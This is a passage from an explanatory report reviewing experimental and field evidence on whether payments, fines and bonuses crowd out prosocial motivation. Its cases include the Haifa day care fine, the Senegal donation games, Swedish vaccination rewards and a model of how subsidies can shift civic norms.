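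One way to avoid this problem is to vary the personal reward and the benefit to the cause separately. In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people at Johns Hopkins University whether they would accept an electric shock in return for a donation of $0 to $20 to a charity of their choice. In one phase, participants could also earn up to $10 for themselves. Each participant made 210 choices, and the researchers carried out a few, chosen at random.

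Personal payment made people more willing to accept a shock but less responsive to the size of the donation. That alone is weak evidence of crowding out, because participants accepted about 81% of offers that included any money, so a larger donation could not change many decisions. Steward and colleagues reply that the pattern also appeared where acceptance was below 100%. Stronger evidence is that participants were generally less willing to accept a shock for no personal payment in the paid phase than in the unpaid phase, although the offers were identical. The possibility of payment seems to have weakened the charitable motive, unless an offer of $0 just looked stingy beside offers of $10.

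Averages can also hide losses among some people when others gain. In a hypothetical village, 30 committed residents each spend 10 hours a month maintaining a path, and 70 others do nothing. After a payment is introduced, the committed residents work 7 hours each and the others work 1.5 hours each. Total work rises 5%, from 300 hours to 315, even though the residents who used to do all of it now do 30% less.

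The effect of incentives also varies between groups. Balliet and colleagues estimated that in 90% of comparable new studies, the true effect on cooperation would fall between −0.18 and 1.58 for punishments and between −0.27 and 1.29 for rewards, so some groups would probably cooperate less with an incentive than without one. Their data include an experiment that Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran with 16 groups of participants around the world, in which players could pay to punish one another. The effect on cooperation was 2.14 in Australia and 1.64 in South Korea, but −0.16 in Greece and −0.15 in Saudi Arabia, though neither negative effect was distinguishable from zero.

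Some of the negative results may be due more to how the experiments were run than to where they were run. Four of the five punishment effects below −0.4 in the data come from experiments that did not pay participants according to their decisions. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues likewise found that people objected more to control when their choices did not affect their pay.

### Blood donors and villagers

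In Mellström and Johannesson's experiment, payment made women less willing to give blood, but Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that rewards can increase donations. The trials that Niza and colleagues pooled are too imprecise to show whether incentives raise or lower donations overall.

Penalties have sometimes backfired outside the laboratory. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, fines meant to shorten hospital stays in Norway lengthened them. In Boston, the fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year, after which it would dock pay. The sick days firefighters claimed then rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year. Many firefighters seem to have abandoned an ethic of working even when unwell. But some may have been taking revenge, because the commissioner had also canceled their holiday bonuses in retaliation for earlier absences, and others may have come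 to see the 15 days as an entitlement.

In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which a bonus gave most people no financial reason to change how much they donated, so any change must have another cause. They visited 104 villages in northern Senegal and had 2,058 people each play two games in private. In one game, a player received 1,200 CFA francs (about $2) and could give any part of it to a village mosque, school or clinic. In the other, the player received 1,000 francs, plus a bonus of 200 for giving at least 200. Giving more did not increase the bonus. A player who gave 500 francs would therefore keep 700 in either game.

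| Gift in the game without a bonus | Players | Average gift without bonus | Average gift with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 francs | 116 | 65 | 246 |
| 200 to 1,000 francs | 1,792 | 441 | 386 |
| Over 1,000 francs | 150 | 1,198 | 825 |
| All players | 2,058 | 475 | 410 |

The middle group gave 13% less when there was a bonus. Lancker and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the satisfaction of giving a little more, even for the part of the gift that it did not reward, which in this report's terms is a failure of separability.

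A simpler explanation is that players had less to give, since they started the bonus game with 1,000 francs instead of 1,200. Someone who always gives a fixed fraction of their money would give a sixth less, and the actual drop was smaller than that. Players gave 40% of the maximum without the bonus and 41% with it. Lancker and colleagues answer that such a habit should lower gifts whichever game came first, whereas gifts fell only when the bonus game came second. But people may also give less in any second game. If they do, the bonus game lowered gifts by about 36 francs in both orders, which giving a fixed fraction could explain. The interviewers also seem not to have tossed the coin every time, since 69% of players began with the game without a bonus, though the results hold among the interviewers whose records look more balanced.

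Generous players reduced their gifts most, which fits the model in which people who care more have more motivation to lose. But chance variation in gifts between games would produce the same pattern, because people who gave unusually large amounts in one game would tend to give less in the other. The pattern was equally strong whichever game came first, as would be expected from chance. The experiment is good evidence that people gave less when there was a bonus, but weaker evidence that the bonus eroded their generosity.

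### Payments for vaccination

*Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment with 5,324 adults in Sweden. The researchers randomly offered some of them a reward for getting a COVID-19 booster within 30 days, and checked the results in official records. Without a reward, 32% got the booster in time. The share rose to 45% with a guaranteed payment of about $20, to 41% with a lottery of the same average value, and to 37% with a $20 donation to charity. After 22 months, the group offered the guaranteed payment was still 8.6 percentage points ahead of the group offered no reward, so the payment didn't only speed up boosters that people would have gotten anyway.

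This rules out strong crowding out on average, but not ordinary crowding out, because nobody knows how many people would have come for $20 if their other motives had been unaffected. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that the incentives raised vaccination in every subgroup they could identify, including people hesitant about vaccines, but they note that some other studies of very hesitant people found no benefit.

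Participants' stated intentions were misleading, because they suggested that most of the rewards had no effect and that the charitable donation backfired. This casts doubt on other studies that rely on what people say. One of them, Serra Garcia and Szech (2021), found that offering $20 reduced demand for COVID-19 vaccines compared with offering nothing, and that only payments of $100 or more raised it significantly. But in Sweden, where researchers could see who was actually vaccinated, $20 was enough to increase vaccination. The Swedish result is evidence against interpreting the drop at $20 as a categorical effect, in which any payment does some harm and a large one makes up for it.

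### Do mixed motives prevent crowding out?

*Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2025) argues that paying people to get vaccinated does little harm because they do it partly to protect themselves. In the reputation model, payment makes a good deed a less clear sign of generosity. But self-interest could always explain an act with mixed motives, so the act was never a clear sign of generosity, even without payment. Kornhauser and colleagues report that their experiment found no crowding out, as they had predicted.

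The argument is weaker when many people would act anyway for their own benefit. In the earlier example of a town with 40 generous residents and 60 others, payment cut the chance that a blood donor was generous from 100% to 50%, and each generous donor lost 5 coins' worth of reputation. Suppose the town now wants people vaccinated. Without payment, all 40 generous residents get the vaccine, and so do 45 of the others, for their own protection. The chance that a vaccinated person is generous is 40 in 85, or 47%. If payment brings in the remaining 15, that chance falls to 40%. Each generous resident then loses about 0.7 coins' worth of reputation, which a payment of 3 coins more than makes up for.

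But if only 5 of the others had been getting vaccinated for their own sake, and payment brought in the remaining 55, the chance would fall from 89% to 40%. Generous residents would lose almost as much as the blood donors did. A selfish reason for an act therefore limits this loss only if many people already do it for that reason.

*Pairing Donations and Discounts Can Backfire* describes two field experiments that sold a consumer product together with a donation to charity, and randomly varied both the price and the donation. This is a harder test of crowding out, because buyers also want the product for themselves. Yet when the donation was large, a lower price did not always increase demand, and people offered a large donation at a discount reported feeling less good about themselves. It seems they could still take the purchase as evidence of their own generosity, and the discount weakened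 that evidence.

Payment can also do harm for reasons unrelated to reputation. Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh (2025), in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, studied 513 American adults who were hesitant about vaccines. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without payment but declined when asked to consider being paid. Considering payment also lowered the perceived safety of the vaccine by 9 percentage points, and positive attitudes toward vaccination as a way of helping others by 10 points. These are again survey answers, so the effect on actual vaccination could be smaller. People may reason that nobody would pay them to take something harmless. Mixed motives don't protect against this inference, so at most they make crowding out through reputation less likely.

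Programmers who contribute to open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, also have mixed motives. Some enjoy the work, some want to help, and some need the program themselves or hope to impress an employer. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 41 studies of such contributors and of people in similar projects. It tests three things that should be true if money crowds out enjoyment.

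The first prediction is that enjoyment will be less closely linked to effort where money is available. It was, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.51 without money. But three of the four samples without money came from a single article, so Omidmand and Nosratabadi do not consider this a valid test. The second prediction is that people who are paid, or who want to be, will enjoy the work less. They enjoyed it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.21 across 11 samples). The third is that the link between money and effort will vary more from study to study than the link between enjoyment and effort, because people interpret money differently in different settings. It varied less, but the estimates of this variation were too imprecise to tell the two apart with confidence.

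The second result is the clearest, but it compares different people at one moment. Companies may hire the volunteers who already enjoy the work most, so paid contributors would report more enjoyment even if pay had reduced it. The samples would also miss contributors who lost interest and left. Omidmand and Nosratabadi accept that correlations like these cannot exclude crowding out within individuals, and recommend following the same contributors before and after their pay begins.

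### When harm is most likely

Incentives most consistently risk crowding out motives when people already care a great deal. The model in the previous section implies this, and the executives in Bohnet and Baytelman's study behaved this way. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* adds three experiments with 2,203 adults and a fundraising campaign among 22,468 alumni. Drawing attention to an incentive was more effective when people had little motivation to help than when they had a lot. Evidence from several methods supports the prediction, so it is fairly firm, although the Senegalese result supports it less than it seems to.

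Public visibility is a less certain warning sign. Ariely, Bracha and Meier conclude in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* that payment is more likely to backfire when the good deed is public. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this, but the direct evidence is mostly their own experiment with 161 students.

People's answers about moving a sofa or getting vaccinated suggest that small payments are riskier than large ones, and in the electric shock experiment a $2 payment sometimes failed to persuade anyone. But the Swedish payment was also small, and it worked. A planner has some reason to test small payments before relying on them, but no good reason to assume they will backfire.

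It is also unclear whether introducing an incentive is riskier where people have been giving voluntarily, because two studies point in opposite directions. In Senegal, gifts fell more when the bonus came second. In the electric shock experiment, people who began with the unpaid choices remained more responsive to the charity once payment was available than people who began with pay. Neither result is conclusive, because the first study had trouble with its coin tosses and the second had only 31 participants.

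Who provides the incentive may matter less than the trust experiments suggest. Balliet and colleagues expected incentives from fellow players to work better than incentives from an authority, because people would suspect the authority of serving itself, but they found no difference. Incentives did work better when the people providing them had to give up something to do so, perhaps because that sacrifice made them seem to care about the group. But these features were not randomly assigned across the studies, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

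## What remains after an incentive is removed

Most of the people described so far still faced an incentive when researchers measured their behavior. Once a payment or fine ends, its direct effect ends too. If people then behave differently from those who never faced the incentive, it must have changed something lasting, such as what they want or what they expect of others.

### Free time after a reward

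Psychologists built a standard test on this idea. In 1971, Edward Deci had 24 students work on a puzzle in three sessions. Half earned a dollar for each solution in the second session only, and the others were never paid. Each session included a break in which the students could go on with the puzzle or do something else. The paid students spent more of the break on the puzzle than the unpaid ones in the second session, but less in the third, when nobody was earning anything.

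With so few students, that difference could have been luck. The paid students may also have worked so hard for the money that they were tired of the puzzle. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett avoided the second problem in 1973 by waiting a week or two before the final measurement. They chose nursery school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens and promised some of them a certificate for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group got nothing. When the pens reappeared in the classroom, the children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others did. The surprise certificate caused no such drop, so the drop seems to come from doing something to get a reward rather than from receiving one.

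*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 such studies. Rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task. The effect (*d*) was −0.40 for rewards given for taking part, −0.36 for finishing and −0.28 for doing well. An effect of −0.40 means that a typical rewarded person spends less free time on the task than about 65% of unrewarded people. Praise, by contrast, increased interest.

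The effect on self-reported interest was much smaller, at −0.15 for rewards for taking part and −0.17 for rewards for finishing. People may be poor judges of their own interest, or the time they spend on the task may partly reflect something else, such as annoyance that the pay has stopped.

A 1994 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that rewards did limited harm, which teachers and employers could easily prevent. Critics accused them of leaving out important experiments and ignoring differences between types of reward. Cameron and Pierce replied that they had included every relevant study. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed, while Cameron's side published *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*,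 a new meta-analysis.

Part of the disagreement was about dull tasks. A reward can't reduce interest that people never had, so averaging in dull tasks makes the harm look smaller than it is for interesting ones. Cameron's side found that rewards for dull tasks increased the time people later chose to spend on them. But it also found harm on interesting tasks when the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people did. So the two sides agree about the case closest to Lepper's certificates. They still disagree about rewards for doing well, where Deci and colleagues found harm and Cameron's side did not.

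These experiments are good evidence that some rewards reduce later interest in an enjoyable activity. They are weaker evidence about cooperation, because a student solving a puzzle doesn't benefit anyone else or have to wonder what other people will do.

### The day care fine

The most famous evidence of lasting damage to cooperation comes from day care centers in Haifa, where late pickups doubled under a fine. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private centers for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late, and they canceled it twelve weeks later.

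| Late pickups per center per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the last four weeks, parents no longer faced a fine for being late, yet those at the centers that had introduced fines were late more than twice as often as in the first four weeks, before the fine. Most parents were still punctual. Based on about 34 children per center, late pickups rose from roughly 5% of all pickups to 11%.

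Lateness did not fall after the fine was removed, and people usually attribute this to a lost norm. On this account, parents had felt that they shouldn't take advantage of the teacher's patience, the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy, and the old feeling did not return. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest this explanation themselves, but they also point out a difficulty with it. If people use free help sparingly and buy as much of a priced service as they like, lateness should have fallen once the help was free again. To explain why it didn't, they have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

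Their other explanation relies on what parents learn about the owner rather than on norms. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not be sure what would happen if they were often late. Some owners might expel the child, while others would never go beyond a small fine. Selfish parents who don't know which type of owner they have will limit their lateness to avoid provoking her. When the owner introduces a fine, they learn that she is the mild type, and 10 shekels is less than the extra time is worth to them. They still know this after the fine is canceled, so lateness stays high even though they care about the teacher as much as before.

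A third possibility is that lateness sustains itself. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for two, so parents have less reason to hurry when they expect others to be late. The fine might have moved the centers from having few late parents to having many. In that case, it mainly changed parents' beliefs about one another. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data are not enough to choose between the explanation based on information and the one based on norms.

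*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centers over 18 weeks, this time recording each family separately. Lateness again rose under a 10-shekel fine and rose further after the fine ended, with the largest increase among families that had already been late most often. This looks more like parents who had always wanted extra time learning what it would cost them than like the fine destroying a sense of obligation. If it had destroyed one, we might expect the punctual families to change most, since they presumably had the most to lose. The evidence is weak, though, because some punctual families may finish work early and have no use for extra time.

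The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein also questioned the original data. The economics website Econlib quoted him in 2005 complaining that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. The managers in the second study agreed to let Rubinstein call them, but the same two researchers ran both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

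In an October draft, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) also listed a seventh center with a fine, where lateness hardly changed. It had 6.25 late pickups a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterward. The published paper omits this center, which was probably one of the two it describes as having incomplete records. Including it would give averages of 7.8, 14.9 and 16.8 for the three periods, so the main result does not depend on the omission.

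Fining late parents does not always backfire. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centers in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had involved parents in designing the fine and explained how lateness affected the staff. It also kept the option of excluding children in extreme cases, so parents had no reason to think the fine was the worst penalty. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. Any of these features could explain why the result differed from Haifa's. The town's figures cover only the first year of the fine, so they do not show what would happen if it ended.

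Online survey respondents who imagined being the Haifa parents also said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would be late as often as before once it was removed. The Swedish vaccination experiment showed that imagined behavior is weak evidence. But no one measured the real parents' motives, and the records cover only four weeks after the fine ended. Haifa is therefore better evidence that a fine's effects can outlast it than that the fine destroyed a norm.

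### Employers who trust less

Researchers can observe both sides of a relationship in a laboratory. Gächter and colleagues ran eight gift-exchange experiments with 500 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. The employer offered a wage and asked for a certain level of effort, and a worker who accepted could choose any level from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort earned the employer 35 points, and each unit after the first cost the worker 7 points.

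Under a trust contract, the wage did not depend on effort. Under an incentive contract, the employer could add a fine for falling short of the requested effort or, in other experiments, a bonus for reaching it. The fine or bonus could not exceed 80 points. An effort of 12 cost the worker 77 points and an effort of 13 cost 84, so an incentive could enforce an effort of at most 12. Any effort beyond that depended on goodwill.

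The students played in phases of ten rounds. Some played under trust contracts throughout, while others played one phase under incentive contracts and the next under trust contracts. In five experiments, they met a randomly chosen partner each round, and in the other three they kept the same one. Fines and bonuses led to similar effort, so the averages below combine them.

| Who played | Effort after incentives ended | Effort in the same phase with no history of incentives |
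|---|---|---|
| Strangers who began with incentives | 1.84 | 4.24 |
| Strangers who began with trust contracts | 2.98 | 4.15 |
| Fixed partners who began with trust contracts | 12.55 | 16.91 |

The first and last differences are statistically significant, but the middle one is not. Experiencing trust before the incentives may therefore have protected strangers from some of the damage. However, the strangers who began with trust contracts started at an effort of 5.26, compared with 4.51 in the group that never had incentives, so relative to where they started, they lost more than the table shows.

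Among fixed partners, pairs who never had incentives worked together better and better over the three phases. Pairs who had incentives put in about the same effort after the incentives were removed as before they were introduced. The incentives seem to have prevented these pairs from improving, a harm that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

Gächter and colleagues attribute most of this loss to lower wages. Employers who had used incentives offered lower wages after the incentives were removed, but among workers who gave more than the minimum, effort rose with the wage about as steeply as in groups with no history of incentives. The incentives had reduced the employers' trust more than the workers' willingness to return a favor.

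That conclusion fits the fixed partners better than the strangers. Gächter and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every employer offered a wage of 200. Among strangers who had begun with incentives, 63.6% of workers would give the minimum effort, compared with 47% of those with no history of incentives, and average effort would be 3.49 instead of 4.63. Lower offers can't explain this gap, since the wage is the same in both cases. Some of the workers who had begun with incentives had become less willing to give anything back, or quicker to punish an offer they thought was poor.

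Employers might trust workers less after using incentives because incentives make goodwill hard to see. When the fine or bonus was large enough to make the requested effort worthwhile, about three-quarters of workers gave exactly the effort that earned them the most, and hardly anyone gave more. An employer who has seen only this has little reason to expect a generous wage to bring extra effort. The wage offers fit this explanation. Among employers who kept the same worker, those who had received more effort in the incentive phase later offered about 20 points more for each extra unit. But Gächter and colleagues infer trust from the wages themselves, and employers might also have offered less because the incentives had made them more selfish.

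For some workers, reciprocity behaved like a state-dependent motive, varying with whether incentives were in place. Strangers who began with incentives sometimes faced a fine or bonus too small to make the requested effort worthwhile. Their effort was then not clearly related to the pay they were offered, even though the self-interested choice was minimum effort, just as it is under a trust contract. Once the incentives were removed, those who gave more than the minimum again gave more effort for a higher wage.

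Even if most workers are still willing to reciprocate, cooperation may not recover by itself, because somebody has to make the first generous offer. An employer who offers a stranger 200 points after a phase of incentives gets an average effort of 3.49, which is worth only about 122 points, a loss of 78. Without the earlier incentives, the loss would be 38. Employers therefore have good reason to keep wages low, and workers then have no generosity to return. Fixed partners are in a better position because they can profit from each other's trust in later rounds.

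### Payments that ended without harm

Conservation programs pay farmers and other land users to protect forests, water or wildlife. Many of these people already have their own reasons to do so, and critics worry that they will do less than before once the payments stop. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) pooled experiments in which 2,894 people who use such resources in real life made 44,540 decisions about conservation. On average, payments increased conservation while they lasted and did not crowd it out after they ended. Payments worked better when local people benefited from the conservation than when outsiders did, but there was no sign that who benefited affected conservation after the payments ended.

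This average covers far more people than the St. Gallen experiments, and they are people a real program might pay, so it is good evidence against expecting harm whenever a payment ends. Losses in some places could still be offset by gains in others. Vorlaufer and colleagues also question how well the existing experiments measure crowding out and how far their results apply outside the game. A real program may pay someone for years, which gives motives much more time to change than a game does.

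The difference from the gift-exchange results may also have to do with trust. A worker in St. Gallen depended on the employer's next offer, so a loss of trust on one side reduced cooperation on both. Someone deciding how much of their own land to leave uncleared doesn't depend on anyone else's generosity. If this is right, removing an incentive should be riskier in relationships that depend on continuing exchanges of favors, but no experiment described here tests that directly.

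Vaccination is another decision that does not depend on a partner's generosity. In 2023, Florian Schneider and colleagues followed up a Swedish trial that had randomly offered some people about $24 for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. If the payment had weakened people's own reasons for being vaccinated, fewer of them should have come for later, unpaid doses. Official records showed no such drop, and surveys found no loss of trust, morals or confidence in the vaccine's safety. The study was large enough to rule out even small negative effects.

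These data are much stronger than those from Haifa, because the researchers randomized individual people and did not have to rely on assistants' notes. But the result concerns a single payment for something people do rarely, so it does not show what happens when an employer or a website rewards the same act every day for a year and then stops.

### How habit can hide a lost motive

People who do something often may also form a habit. In 2009, Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy reported two studies in which they paid students to go to the gym several times in a month. After the payments ended, these students' attendance had risen markedly relative to the control groups. The whole gain came from students who had not gone regularly before.

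Charness and Gneezy interpret this as habit formation, in which doing something repeatedly makes it easier or more attractive to do again. A new gymgoer has learned where everything is, made room in the week and perhaps begun to enjoy the exercise. People who already went regularly had less to gain in these ways. They also had the most motivation to lose, so an average gain driven by newcomers is weak evidence that they kept it.

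Habit can also hide a loss of motivation within one person. In the earlier example of the village path, a resident gained 4 from each hour of work, valued helping at 10 and so worked 14 hours. Suppose the village pays a subsidy for a year, which permanently lowers the value the resident places on helping to 7, while the routine of going out to the path becomes worth 3.

| | Personal gain | Value of helping | Habit | Hours worked |
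|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Just after it ends | 4 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| After the routine lapses | 4 | 7 | 0 | 11 |

When the subsidy ends, the resident goes on working 14 hours, and the village concludes that the subsidy did no harm. Then a flood closes the path for a season. By the time it reopens, the resident has lost the habit, which had added 3 hours, and works only 11. If the habit had added 5 hours, the resident would at first have worked 16, and the village might have thought that the subsidy had strengthened the resident's motive, even though it had weakened it.

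Wanting to help and having a habit also differ in what they lead people to do elsewhere. A resident who wants to help the village will probably turn up when a different path needs clearing or a neighbor's roof blows off. A habit of clearing this path on Saturday mornings may not carry over to either. Habit is also an unlikely explanation for the Swedish vaccination result, because one injection is not enough to form a routine.

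Researchers can also make the reverse mistake and take a new routine for a lost norm. During the twelve weeks of the Haifa fine, some parents may have agreed to stay later at work or started running an errand on the way to the center. After the fine ended, they could have kept these routines and continued to arrive late while feeling as bad about it as they did before the fine began.

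## How incentives can change the norms of a population

Over a few weeks, a fine or bonus mostly affects people whose values are already settled, but over years people also acquire new values, partly by copying those around them. An incentive that makes cooperative people seem rarer than they are can therefore weaken a norm, even if it doesn't directly change anyone's values.

### Copying what pays and what seems common

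Sung-Ha Hwang and Samuel Bowles built a model of this process, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes present in their survey. Its population has two types. Civic residents contribute to a public good at a cost *g* and receive a subsidy *s* if there is one. Selfish residents contribute nothing and receive nothing. From time to time people reconsider which type to be, under three influences:

- **What pays.** People can see what others earn but not how satisfied they are, so civic residents look worse off by *g* − *s*. The weight on this difference is β (beta).
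- **What seems common.** People tend to adopt whichever type they think most others are, since we often come to prefer what we often see. The weight on this conformity is α (alpha), between 0 and 1.
- **Upbringing.** In each period, schools, families and religious groups convert a fraction γ (gamma) of the selfish residents into civic ones, whatever the incentives.

The subsidy makes being civic less costly, as the planner intends, but it also affects what seems common. Without a subsidy, everyone can tell how many civic residents there are, because only they contribute. With a subsidy, an onlooker may think that a contributor did it for the money, or that everyone acts selfishly once money is involved. If the true civic share is *p*, people then perceive a share of

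p̃ = *p*(1 + Λc + *s*Λm).

Here Λc (capital lambda) is the effect of having any subsidy, and Λm is the further effect of each unit of subsidy. Both are zero or negative. They resemble λc and λm in the earlier model of one resident, except that they measure the effect on what people believe about others, not on how much anyone cares.

Each type has a score for how well it attracts and keeps followers:

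civic score = *r*₀ + α(p̃ − ½) + (1 − α)[β(*s* − *g*) + γ(1 − *p*)/*p*]

selfish score = *r*₀ + α(½ − p̃) + (1 − α)[β(*g* − *s*) − γ]

The constant *r*₀ covers influences common to both types. The last term in the civic score is the period's converts, γ(1 − *p*), divided among the existing civic residents. The civic share changes at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the scores, and it stops changing when the scores are equal. That happens when

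(p̃ − ½) × α/(1 − α) = β(*g* − *s*) − γ/(2*p*).

The civic share rises whenever the pull of the apparent majority (the left side) is larger than the financial disadvantage of being civic minus the help from upbringing (the right side). A planner who assumed separability would expect the subsidy to shrink the right side without changing the left.

### A subsidy that backfires but does no lasting harm

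Two invented towns illustrate outcomes the model can produce. In both, Λm is zero, so only the presence of a subsidy distorts what people perceive.

Conformity is weak in the first town, where α is 0.2, β is 1, and γ and *g* are both 0.4. Without a subsidy, half the residents are civic. The town then pays a subsidy of 0.02, a twentieth of the cost of contributing.

| Effect on perceptions (Λc) | Civic share settles at | Result |
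|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.541 | Separability |
| −0.1 | 0.514 | Crowding out |
| −0.4 | 0.458 | Strong crowding out |

In the last row, residents initially perceive a civic share of 0.3 instead of 0.5. This lowers the left side of the equation by 0.05, while the subsidy lowers the right side by 0.02, so the civic share falls. A subsidy above 0.05 would have raised the civic share despite the misperception.

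Bowles and Polanía-Reyes write the initial effect of each unit of subsidy as

β + α/(1 − α) × *p*\*(Λm + Λc/*s*),

where *p*\* is the civic share before the subsidy. Because *p*\* multiplies the loss, a subsidy can do the most harm where most people are already civic. Good schools and families raise *p*\*, so they also raise the amount that a subsidy can destroy.

When the first town ends its subsidy, the civic share returns to 0.5, because it can't settle at any other level. Closing half the gap takes about three periods, so someone who checked too soon could mistake a slow recovery for a permanent loss.

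### A subsidy that tips a town

In the second town, conformity is stronger, with α = 0.5, β = 1, γ = 0.3 and again *g* = 0.4. The civic share starts at 0.95 and would rise toward 1 if the town did nothing. But the town introduces a subsidy of 0.02, and Λc is −0.4, so residents immediately perceive a civic share of 0.57. The true share then starts to fall, ending near 0.197 if the subsidy stays in place.

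Without a subsidy, this town's civic share settles at either 1 (everyone is civic) or about 0.221, with a tipping point between them at 0.679. If the subsidy ends while the share is still above the tipping point, the share climbs back toward 1, but if it ends after the share has fallen below that point, the share settles near 0.221.

The true share takes about 7 periods to fall to 0.85 and about 12 to reach the tipping point. More than two-thirds of residents are still contributing when the loss becomes permanent. If the town waits to end the subsidy until the share has fallen to 0.197, the share then rises slightly to 0.221, which could look like the start of a recovery.

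Residents perceive one another accurately again as soon as the subsidy ends, but the damage lasts because the town actually has fewer civic residents to copy. The damage is also much harder to repair than to cause. A temporary subsidy could push the town back over the tipping point, but only if it exceeded 0.3, or three-quarters of the cost of contributing. A planner who ignored the misperception would calculate that 0.13 was enough.

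Lasting damage requires strong conformity because conformity is the only influence in the model that favors the civic type more as it becomes more common. The financial disadvantage is the same however many people contribute, and upbringing helps each civic resident more when there are few of them. With weak conformity, the share of civic residents can therefore settle at only one level. For a fully civic town to sustain itself, α/(1 − α) must exceed 2β*g* − γ. This requires α to be above 1/3 in the second town, where it is 1/2, and above 2/7 in the first, where it is only 1/5.

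Even with strong conformity, the result depends on a large misperception. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that "he did it for the money" is a convincing explanation only when the subsidy exceeds the cost of helping. A subsidy of 0.02 is far below a cost of 0.4, so a Λc of −0.4 requires residents to assume that any payment makes people selfish. Onlookers could also make the opposite mistake and credit a paid contributor with generosity, but the model assumes this happens less.

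Hwang and Bowles (2019), in *Incentives, Socialization, and Civic Preferences*, study a far-sighted planner who understands this process and sets material incentives to make citizens more civic.

### Trust under weak and moderate enforcement

In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) studied the spread of values on a small scale in the laboratory, because it is hard to observe in a whole town. One player decided whether to offer another a contract. Without a contract, each got $0.50. If the second player honored a contract, each got $1.50. If the second player cheated, chance decided whether a penalty followed. With a penalty, the first player still got $1.50 and the cheat got $1.20. Without one, the first player got $0.20 and the cheat got $2.50.

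| Chance of a penalty | Cheat's average earnings | Victim's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

Bohnet and colleagues predicted that moderate enforcement would be worst for honesty. With a 50% chance of a penalty, the first player gains by offering a contract even to a known cheat. Cheats then get as many contracts as honest people and earn more from each, so if people copy those who earn more, honesty dies out. With a 10% chance, the first player is better off offering contracts only to people who seem trustworthy, so honesty can spread. With a 90% chance, cheating is unprofitable, and the two types earn the same.

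In the main experiment, 138 students at Berkeley and Harvard played nine rounds with changing, anonymous partners. The chance of a penalty was 10%, 50% or 90% in the first three rounds, depending on the group, and 10% for everyone after that. Second players honored 41% of offered contracts in round 4 and 77% in round 9. Of the 69 second players, 33 switched from cheating to honoring contracts, and only 4 switched in some other way. Honesty was highest in the last round, when a good reputation had no further use.

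The students became more trustworthy under weak enforcement, but probably not in the way the theory describes. The theory requires first players to recognize honest partners, which anonymity prevented. Bohnet and colleagues call the test conservative for that reason, but their appendix shows that without a usable signal, honesty should decline under weak enforcement. Another possible explanation is reciprocity. An offer shows trust when the chance of a penalty is 10%, but not when it is 50%, because making an offer is then simply profitable. Some students under weak enforcement may have wanted to return the trust they were shown.

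The experiment offers little evidence of lasting damage. In round 4, just after moderate enforcement ended, only 2 of 28 pairs completed an honored contract, compared with 8 of 27 pairs that had experienced only weak enforcement. By round 9, the numbers were 8 and 10. The early gap may reflect adjustment to the new rules rather than lost honesty, since groups coming from 90% enforcement also started badly, with 2 of 14, although the theory predicts no change in their values.

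Better enforcement can also make trust more useful. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (2025), Bartling, Fehr and colleagues had employers and workers trade over 15 periods. They raised or lowered employers' trust by showing them real examples of earlier workers' good or bad effort. When employers could break their wage promises and could not recognize workers they had met before, extra trust had no effect. When wage promises were binding, extra trust raised wages and effort for a while. When employers could also track each worker's past performance, the gains were large and lasted until near the end of the experiment.

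In that last setting, high trust and low trust were each self-sustaining, like the two resting points in the second town. Trusting employers offered high wages and learned which workers would reciprocate, while distrustful employers offered low wages and never found out. Unlike a fine, the helpful rules restricted employers and left workers free to choose their effort. The rules made goodwill easier to see, whereas the subsidy in Hwang and Bowles's model hides it.

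### A tax norm that recovered slowly

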